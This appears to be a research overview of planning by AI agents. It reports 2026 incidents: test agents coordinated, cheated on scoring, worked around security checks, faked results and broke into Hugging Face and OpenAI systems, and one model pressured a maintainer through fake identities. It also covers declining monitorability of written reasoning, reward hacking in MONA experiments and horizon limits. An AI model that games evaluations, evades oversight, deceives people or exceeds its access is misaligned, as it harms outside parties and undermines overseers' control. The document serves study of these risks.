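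Luo and colleagues had more success with another method. They measured how the activations naturally change when an action becomes better or worse, for example when a blocked square becomes free, and pushed them in the same way. Combined with the probe, this raised the shopping score of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.358 to 0.452, out of a maximum of 1. Leela similarly computes a winning move in some chess puzzles but plays another. Poor performance is therefore not good evidence that an agent has failed to evaluate its options, and a fairly small intervention may bring out some of the missing ability.

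### Designs that continue reasoning without text

Developers can let a model do more hidden computation by using a looped transformer, which runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs the same 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without doubling the weights it stores. Raschka considers much of the excitement about looping overblown.

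Other designs feed activations back into the bottom of the network. In one called Coconut, the model's final activations become its next input, so it can take many reasoning steps without writing any words. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang, Cai and colleagues still writes a token at every step, but combines it with the final activations from the step before:

input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

The vector h holds those activations, e represents the token, and W_H and W_G are learned weight matrices. The function σ turns the token's part into numbers between 0 and 1, each of which scales one activation (⊙).

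Activations fed back into a model can carry far more information than the text it writes. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 conveys at most 17 bits, while the activations consist of thousands of numbers. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters and found that feeding back the activations made them about as good as standard models trained on 1.5 times as much text, while adding less than 1% to the computation for each token. The models also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they kept some intermediate results in their activations.

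Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* compares such designs by how long a chain of calculations they allow between pieces of ordinary text. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

where L is the number of layers, D is the number of activations per token in each layer, and T is the length of the text. With 60 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, this comes to 5,160. Running all the layers twice doubles it to 10,320. A model like Coconut that took 1,000 hidden steps would have a depth of more than 5 million. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Agents could extend the chain further by storing activations as memories or sending them to each other, and a plan could then develop over a whole task without appearing in words.

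*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models designed to reason in activations can become less accurate if they continue for too long. The early steps produce candidate answers, while later steps mostly rearrange them and can weaken the correct one. Estimating when to stop reasoning raised accuracy on arithmetic problems by up to 7.2 percentage points and reduced the hidden computation by up to 29%.

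The dispute over these designs became public in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

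Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is much closer to an ordinary transformer than to Coconut, and looping 32 layers twice would not necessarily make a model harder to monitor than using 64 layers once. Greenblatt objected that Pachocki had not said whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops. Making an ordinary model deeper requires training a deeper network, but developers might be able to add loops to some looped models with little or no further training.

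### Whether written reasoning reports what drives a choice

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to give each answer after every step of its reasoning. At first its preferred answer kept changing. Then, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended, the model settled on an answer with high confidence. The steps it wrote afterwards did not change that answer's probability. Stopping the model at that point shortened its reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy.

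A model can therefore keep writing what looks like deliberation after it has settled on an answer. But the earlier steps did affect the outcome, so written reasoning still has some value as evidence. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model could not do the task without it. A model that can trace only seven steps internally has to write something down to follow a path of 20. But it may be able to make a simple choice, such as whether to ignore an instruction, without writing anything, and then produce a justification that played no part in the decision. Monitoring written reasoning is therefore probably more reliable for long plans than for short decisions.

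Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's wider tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

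The cause of the decline is uncertain. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper design being a significant contributor. Pachocki agrees that monitoring written reasoning is fragile and becoming harder, but attributes the trend to causes that do not depend on the design. If Pachocki is right, developers could lose much of what they now learn from reading this reasoning even if they keep their models as shallow as today's.

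## Cases where AI agents' actions reached other machines, people and the physical world

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own. The same month, an agent in a British government test used false identities to pressure a programmer, and another agent sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. These agents all acted through software. Language models also control robots, but mostly for short tasks. Driverless cars already operate in city traffic.

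### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each on a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents. Some tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other came from those 198.

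On July 8, an agent that was stuck on its task noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages. It left a message there asking for ideas, and others replied. By the end of July 13, this improvised message board had roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

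Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Many did not simply submit it, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the flag alone would have earned a perfect score. The agents' mistaken belief about the scoring helped cause the harm.

The agents looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate. Some hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier attempts, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet. The next day, agents extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands on those servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack.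 Many stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

In its technical report, OpenAI states that the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied part of that data into public datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company could replace the stolen credentials but could not be sure of recovering every copy of the data.

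### How far ahead the agents planned

The agents' transcripts contain some explicit plans. One agent was preparing to tamper with the scoring of its own task, partly as an experiment. It was more than 90% sure of the evidence for the flag it had calculated. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and put the risk of ruining its attempt at perhaps more than 20%. It removed the tampering code minutes before submitting its answer. The agent met all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning, because it formed a plan, evaluated it by predicting the consequences and acted on the result. But it did this in writing, so we can't tell from this example how much planning went on in its activations.

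The agents made their longest plans as a group. An agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, then organised hundreds of others. It assigned work on three approaches: substituting easier programs for the ones agents had to attack, altering the records of agents' actions, and tampering with the scoring process. Nine of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

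Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. One tried to force its virtual computer to restart and never reported back, and other agents then warned against trying it again. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. Agents could pass on notes and unfinished work, so a project could continue after the agent that started it had stopped.

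The attack on Hugging Face was less carefully thought out. The investigators used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
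| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or dividing up the work | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents often had no clear explanation of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. The agent that first ran its own commands on the servers, and then coordinated much of the attack, had a reason to explore rather than a detailed plan. It reasoned that other agents' hidden records might contain something new even if every earlier attempt had failed.

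The 66 agents that sought credentials or infrastructure are some evidence for instrumental convergence, since access was useful to agents with different tasks and they shared it freely. But most of them had the narrow goal of passing a test, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they sought lasting control over Hugging Face.

The agents' attempts to avoid detection were also short-sighted. They frequently worked around automatic security checks that blocked their next step, but the investigators found that they rarely reasoned about how to hide from people, and did so weakly. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope", but continued after noting that the task was impossible and that other agents were taking part in the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an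 agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried.

Training may explain some of this without any long-range plan. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour. An agent could have tried to get into other systems because similar attempts had earned reward before, as Baum's account of the incident would predict. The two explanations are compatible, since a learned habit of looking for ways around restrictions could supply the options that an agent then compares in writing.

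### What the investigators could not see

The investigators had the agents' actions, messages and written reasoning. OpenAI told them the research model was unavailable even to its own researchers, so they could not run it and test its activations, as researchers have done with the Sokoban and chess networks. An agent's statement that it wanted information about the scorer is evidence of its motive, but the agent may have decided what to do before writing it. The investigators also cannot tell from the transcripts whether an agent compared several plans internally and wrote down only one.

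Agents also faked results in at least 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model, one of the two involved in the attack, made errors that they did not notice for some time. The figures for messages and participants are more reliable than the classification of motives because the investigators could check those figures against the message board.

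OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking. OpenAI says its products' safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. The agents also had large budgets and, in many cases, impossible tasks. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. It is better evidence of what they might do when a safeguard fails, because turning off a filter does not give a model a tendency to break into other computers.

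### OpenAI's own research computers

Agents had started a message board before the one of July 8. On May 12, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By late May, the agents had also found a way onto the internet, and an internal team at OpenAI had seen some of this activity.

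On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board, but the staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, heavy use by agents made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day.

These warnings came weeks before the break-in, but the people responsible for the July repair did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the flaws that agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for new ones.

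From July 9, an agent targeting OpenAI's computers worked on replacing a trusted program in the package store with an altered copy. If its target machine later restarted and loaded the copy, the agent would gain control of that machine and could complete its task. The agent made the substitution, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the altered program. The agent had represented how OpenAI's infrastructure would respond to a restart, so its plan extended well beyond the program it was supposed to attack.

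On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. In a separate test that day, agents running on another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. A different model had already worked out much of the attack for them.

This resembles a commenter's suggestion on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* that a harmful goal could survive in text. OpenAI says one cause of the incident was that agents adopted goals from one another.

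Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Cohen and Hutter had argued that advanced agents would try to control how they receive their reward. These agents tried to control their scores, but the scores came from an evaluation rather than training, and the attempts stayed within a few companies' computers.

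A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the tests. The next day, the company connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on July 16. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 parts of the package store and began rebuilding the cluster. On July 25, they stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or the operation of its products.

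### Real targets in a supposed simulation

Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched other transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found no other cases as severe as the first four.

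In these incidents, Claude may have planned only against simulated companies, but its commands reached real ones. If it believed what it was told in the test, the attacks are weak evidence of whether it would knowingly harm an outsider. They do show that a restriction on an agent's plans can fail when the agent is wrong about its surroundings. Any evaluation that asks a model to attack a simulated target depends on the people running it to keep the simulation isolated from real systems.

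### Pressure on a software maintainer

During the Hugging Face attack, one agent discovered that it could send email from a computer it had broken into. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked for consent on the message board. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The first agent dropped the idea, although both agents were willing to use stolen credentials.

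The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, gave seven models the same hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the test allowed internet access and disabled filters against misuse. Agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, according to the institute's statement, which appears in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

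In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes the institute as saying the maintainer caught the code and rejected it. The institute knows of no real-world harm.

This is the clearest of the July cases in which a plan involved a person. If the agent chose this approach by planning, it would have had to predict that the maintainer might refuse the code and that support from seemingly independent people could change the outcome. It also had to carry out several steps before the code could be useful. But human attackers have used the same tactic, and the model's training text probably includes accounts of it, so the model could have followed a familiar pattern without working out how the maintainer would react.

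The institute later replayed the scenario to test whether the model had failed to realise that its target was real. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reports that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. It therefore seems to have known this without using the knowledge to choose its actions, much as the agents that Luo and colleagues studied could represent a better move and still make a worse one.

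The replay is good evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but a model may still have doubted that the whole situation was real. It can read that a person is real and treat that statement as part of a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and said more often that they were being tested, so some of their better behaviour may depend on recognising a test and might not carry over to ordinary use.

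Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). The description fits the false identities whatever the model's longer-term goals were. Mythos 5 was still working on its assigned hacking challenge, and a model can deceive a person to complete a task without having a hidden goal that persists across tasks.

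### A false tip and experiments on persuasion

The Philadelphia case required much less planning. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed it on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of those cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

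The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic judged the overall impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The tip reached people, but the agent could have filled in the web form without predicting what detectives would do with the answers. A false legal citation can likewise reach a court without any plan to mislead a judge. The case is therefore evidence of poor control over an agent's actions, but only weak evidence of planning about people. The tip could have wasted police time or cast suspicion on an innocent person whether or not the agent had planned ahead.

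Persuasion experiments measure how well a model could influence people if it tried, which is a different part of the risk. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

These results make the maintainer case more worrying, because a future agent might choose better arguments than Mythos 5 did. But the researchers designed the experiments to measure persuasion, so a model that persuaded someone was doing what the researchers wanted. The results show that models can persuade people, but not that models tend to manipulate people for their own purposes. They also don't show that a model can keep someone cooperating through a long series of requests, which a plan to gain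 power through people might require.

### Robots that still need help

Researchers connect language models to robots in two main ways. Some train a model to predict the robot's movements directly from camera images and instructions. Others have the model write a short program that calls on ready-made skills, such as finding an object or moving an arm. People can read the plan in this program, but the code does not show how the model chose that plan.

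*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of this research, sorts robots into six levels of independence, from direct remote control to full autonomy anywhere. It places today's general-purpose robot models at the fourth level. They can follow instructions in ordinary language and complete tasks with several steps, but a person must be ready to help when asked. At the next level, a robot would complete long jobs within a particular domain with nobody on site. The survey finds no evidence that any system does this reliably over long periods and across a broad range of tasks.

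Current demonstrations mostly involve a limited set of tasks, a short deployment or a controlled setting, partly because errors accumulate. A robot that grips a cup slightly off-centre may end up in a position its training did not cover, which makes the next movement more likely to fail. For example, if each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and the robot cannot recover from a failure, it completes the task 36% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, it completes the task 82% of the time.

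The survey attributes much of the problem to robots continuing without checking whether their last action worked. It recommends that they observe the result of each step, work out what went wrong and revise the plan. This would make robots more useful, but it would also let them pursue a bad objective for longer without help. For now, difficulty carrying out plans limits language models more in the physical world than online. The agents at OpenAI could try an attack hundreds of times and share whichever version worked, but a robot can't retry after some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

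### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show that the ability to act in the physical world does not by itself make planning dangerous. They plan routes and movements, and a mistake can kill someone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

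The cars still make mistakes that few people would make. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet. The low crash rate is an average over many miles, so the cars can still perform poorly in unusual situations like these.

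The car that tried to pass the patrol cars may have treated them as obstacles rather than as an instruction to stop. A system with a narrow world model can make this error because it does not represent what other people intend. A better model of the police would make the car safer, as long as its objective was still to drive passengers safely and obey the law.

The cars did not resist when Waymo suspended their freeway service, and they continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Their planning covers lanes, junctions and other road users, and nothing in the reports suggests that it covers regulators or staying in service.

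## Proposals to limit how far and over what a model plans

Driverless cars plan over roads and little else because their developers built them for one job. Developers could try to put similar limits on more general systems. The options Bengio and colleagues list include narrowing what a system knows, reducing the actions open to it and shortening its planning horizon. If planning is dangerous because of how much it covers and how far ahead it looks, such limits should make a system safer. Researchers have run small experiments to test whether shortening the horizon makes systems safer, but most of the other proposals have not been tried.

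### An agent that plans only N steps ahead

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but never plans more than N steps ahead. It learns as accurate a model of the world as it can, then plans in an altered copy of that model in which nothing after step N counts toward the score. It takes the action that scores best in the copy and plans again at the next step.

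An agent that plans only N steps ahead would never invest in a new ability that pays off only after N steps, so people could more easily foresee where its actions were leading. Mistakes in its reward about the distant future would have no immediate effect. Holtman adds that people could exploit its short-sightedness if they had to fight it.

The same method can narrow what a plan covers. Holtman designs another agent with a stop button that works in the real world but has no effect in the model the agent plans with. This agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, much like the earlier agent whose world model left out its off switch. But it may have an indirect reason if its model includes people who would try to use the button. For example, if it is rewarded for making paperclips, it might plan to threaten people into helping, and predict that the threats will work better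 if it first blocks their access to the button.

Holtman's designs are mathematical and assume that engineers write the planner. A network that learned to plan in its activations, like the Sokoban network, has no setting for the planning horizon N, so its developers would have to influence its horizon through training.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward later, even if nobody understands why they work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a training method that removes this effect. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In a situation s, the two methods train an agent to choose the action a that maximizes different sums:

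- Ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected later rewards
- MONA: r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer, which may be a person or another program, must make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer rates each step as useful.

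The researchers tested whether MONA prevents reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. In the simplest test, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the task when a box falls in. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in both boxes and earn points for both. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately, so MONA does not encourage it unless the overseer approves. The agent behaved as intended when it optimized one step at a time, but learned to block the camera when the researchers gave it a longer horizon.

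*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data released for a neural-network version of this test. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA, it never cheated and did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time.

The other two tests used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

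After ordinary training, the model encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances more favourably than the identical finances of an English teacher, and scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and the same change made little difference to its score.

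In the programming test, the model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. The MONA model earned less reward, but its programs did better on a more thorough set of hidden tests.

These results support the argument that a longer horizon allows more harmful plans, since both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimized. But the language-model tests had only two steps each. MONA also limits only what training encourages, so a model could still plan many steps ahead in its activations or written reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a lasting character might pursue reward hacks that its training did not encourage.

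### What MONA costs

The overseer's approval must be based on predicted rather than observed results. In one version of the loan test, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and measuring how well it did. The model being trained learned to pass the nationality to this copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned. Because approval has to rely on prediction, the agent can be only as far-sighted as its overseer.

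Heath replaced the grid agent's ideal overseer with a small model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe.

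MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it.

The researchers who proposed MONA did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025, because they thought developers could correct those systems by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward. The break-in at Hugging Face has since weakened that assumption, because it happened despite early warnings.

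### How short is short enough

A limit on the horizon works only if dangerous plans are longer than useful ones, and nobody knows how long a dangerous plan has to be. An agent can delete a company's backups with one command, while a useful repair to its software may take hundreds. MONA does not address harm done in a single step. In the programming test, for example, a model could write a program that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers.

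Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. They admit that this could severely restrict a system far more capable than people, and that nobody can say how small the steps would have to be. The word "step" also has no fixed meaning, since it could refer to one keystroke or an hour of work.

A safe planning horizon is harder to find when the agent keeps replanning. In the earlier off-switch example, an agent that looks five steps ahead leaves the switch alone at the start. But two steps before the possible shutdown, its horizon extends far enough past the shutdown that disabling the switch becomes worthwhile. Only a horizon of three steps or fewer would remove the incentive throughout that task, and nobody would know the numbers needed to calculate this limit for a real system.

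A group of agents can also carry out a project longer than any member's planning horizon by handing off unfinished work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Short horizons are more useful against plans that require patience, such as deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well until its training ends.

### Science without people

A developer could instead limit what a model plans about, without limiting how far ahead it plans. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses "STEM AI", a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect its internals to make sure it was not thinking about anything else. A system that knew little about people would be much less able to trick them.

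In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give further reasons to avoid systems that model people. They imagine asking an AI system to design a city's public transport, then checking the design before building it. A design that looks good probably is good if the system has learned about transport but not about people, whereas a system that has learned what people approve of may have found a design that only looks good. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the exam a worse measure of what the student knows.

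Their other main concern is programming errors. A bug that reversed the objective of a puzzle-solving system might make it solve puzzles badly, but the same bug in a system built around human preferences could make it pursue what people least want. They also argue that a system that predicts people well is only a small change away from one that manipulates them.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who wrote them, as chess records and computer code do. Checking the results can also reintroduce the problem, because developers who reject bad-looking designs and rebuild the system each time may end up with a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than in a system that models people directly.

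Hubinger also points out that a system that thinks only about science could still build a second system that thinks about people. Preventing this would require much better tools for inspecting networks. Researchers can read and edit the plans of a small Sokoban network, but they cannot yet show that a large model is not thinking about a particular subject.

It is also unclear how useful such a system would be. Hubinger thinks advances in areas such as protein folding could bring enormous benefits, perhaps more than any other use of AI. But a system that cannot think about people cannot help researchers make other AI systems serve people. It could even increase the risk by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no safer. Developers would also have to give up general models trained on human writing, which are now the leading systems for much of mathematics and science.

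Chess networks trained on their own games can plan well without knowing about people. This is weaker evidence that STEM AI could do the same, because the rules of engineering don't specify the task completely, as the rules of chess do.

### Limits fitted to a job

Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes choosing a system's limits to suit its job. A "bounded" AI could have large effects within one domain, but its developers would keep it too weak in other areas to cause a catastrophe. They would also make sure that people could notice and stop harmful effects in time. For each job, the essay lists abilities that the system needs and abilities that it must not have:

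| Job | Needs | Must not have |
|---|---|---|
| Drug research assistant | Reading papers, searching for compounds, designing experiments | Good models of human psychology, the skill to copy itself elsewhere |
| Personal computer assistant | General computer skills | The skill to get around security measures, free communication with the internet |
| Programming agent | Writing and testing software | The ability to improve itself or plant hidden flaws |

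The drug assistant looks the most feasible, because a system can search for compounds without understanding office politics. The essay cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a working example of a useful, bounded system. The programming agent is much harder to bound because it must be able to find and fix security flaws but not create them, and finding and fixing them takes most of the knowledge needed to create them. Mateusz calls such domains high-risk and acknowledges that they are common.

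The essay does not show that any set of abilities is strong enough to bring most of the benefits of very advanced AI but weak enough to be safe. Its case rests partly on how uneven models were in early 2025, when a model could answer doctoral-level questions but not play noughts and crosses perfectly. Models have improved a great deal since then, and developers cannot count on such gaps to last. A model's limits can also change after training, because a program that gives it memory and tools may let it do things it could not do alone.

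### A system that explains but does not act

Bengio and colleagues propose removing goals instead of restricting plans. In their "Scientist AI", a world model would generate theories of cause and effect to explain the available data, and an "inference machine" would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer.

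The system would consider all plausible theories instead of settling on one. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one gives a proposed action a 2% chance of causing serious harm and the other gives it 30%. The system would report the average, 16%. If its developers used it to block another AI agent's actions whenever the estimated chance of serious harm exceeded 5%, it would block this one. A system that had settled on the first theory would have allowed it.

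Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world, since a prediction about an election may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. They also want training to reward only one correct probability for each question, so that the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. In practice, a neural network would only approximate that probability. When they proposed this, the methods they wanted to use had worked only for short theories in particular fields, on networks much smaller than the leading models.

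A harder problem is that some questions may be impossible to answer without planning. Hubinger argues that a system that can identify the best action in a situation probably has to run some kind of optimization to find it. The chess experiments support this, since Leela's network learned to look ahead even though it was trained only to predict the results of a search.

Using planning to find an answer does not give a system a goal beyond that answer. A Scientist AI's training would never show it the effects of its outputs on the world, so Cohen and Hutter's argument about imitation also applies to it, and any planner inside it would probably represent its actions as affecting only the current calculation. The claim that such a system would have no goals is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it would not plan.

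Users could still supply a goal to a system that has none of its own. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some aim, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again, so that the person and the system together would be an agent. They also acknowledge that requests for plans could bring back dangerous intermediate goals. They propose having a second copy of the system check questions and answers for possible harm, and call for laws and treaties as well because they do not think technical measures alone can prevent misuse.

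### Laws about planning

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which choose between plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. They thought such an agent would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that safety tests were unlikely to reveal this, so they also proposed strict controls on the resources needed to build one.

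This approach would spare regulators from having to detect planning inside a finished system, which is difficult even for researchers with full access to a small network. But regulators would have to decide in advance which resources make a dangerous planner possible, and that threshold would change as training became more efficient.

Osogami's 2025 proposal would regulate agents by how many actions they carry out autonomously in sequence, which is easier to observe. Osogami argues that limits based on computing power miss agents whose abilities come mainly from the computation they do while running. Regulators could count actions from an agent's logs, but they would need rules for work split between agents, since a limit on each agent in the Hugging Face attack might not have limited the group. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows that a short sequence can also do harm.

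The main AI rules in the European Union and the United States do not depend on how far ahead a system can plan. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials may also consider its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closest to a rule about planning. It lists long-horizon planning among the abilities companies should consider when they assess risks, but sets no limit on such planning.

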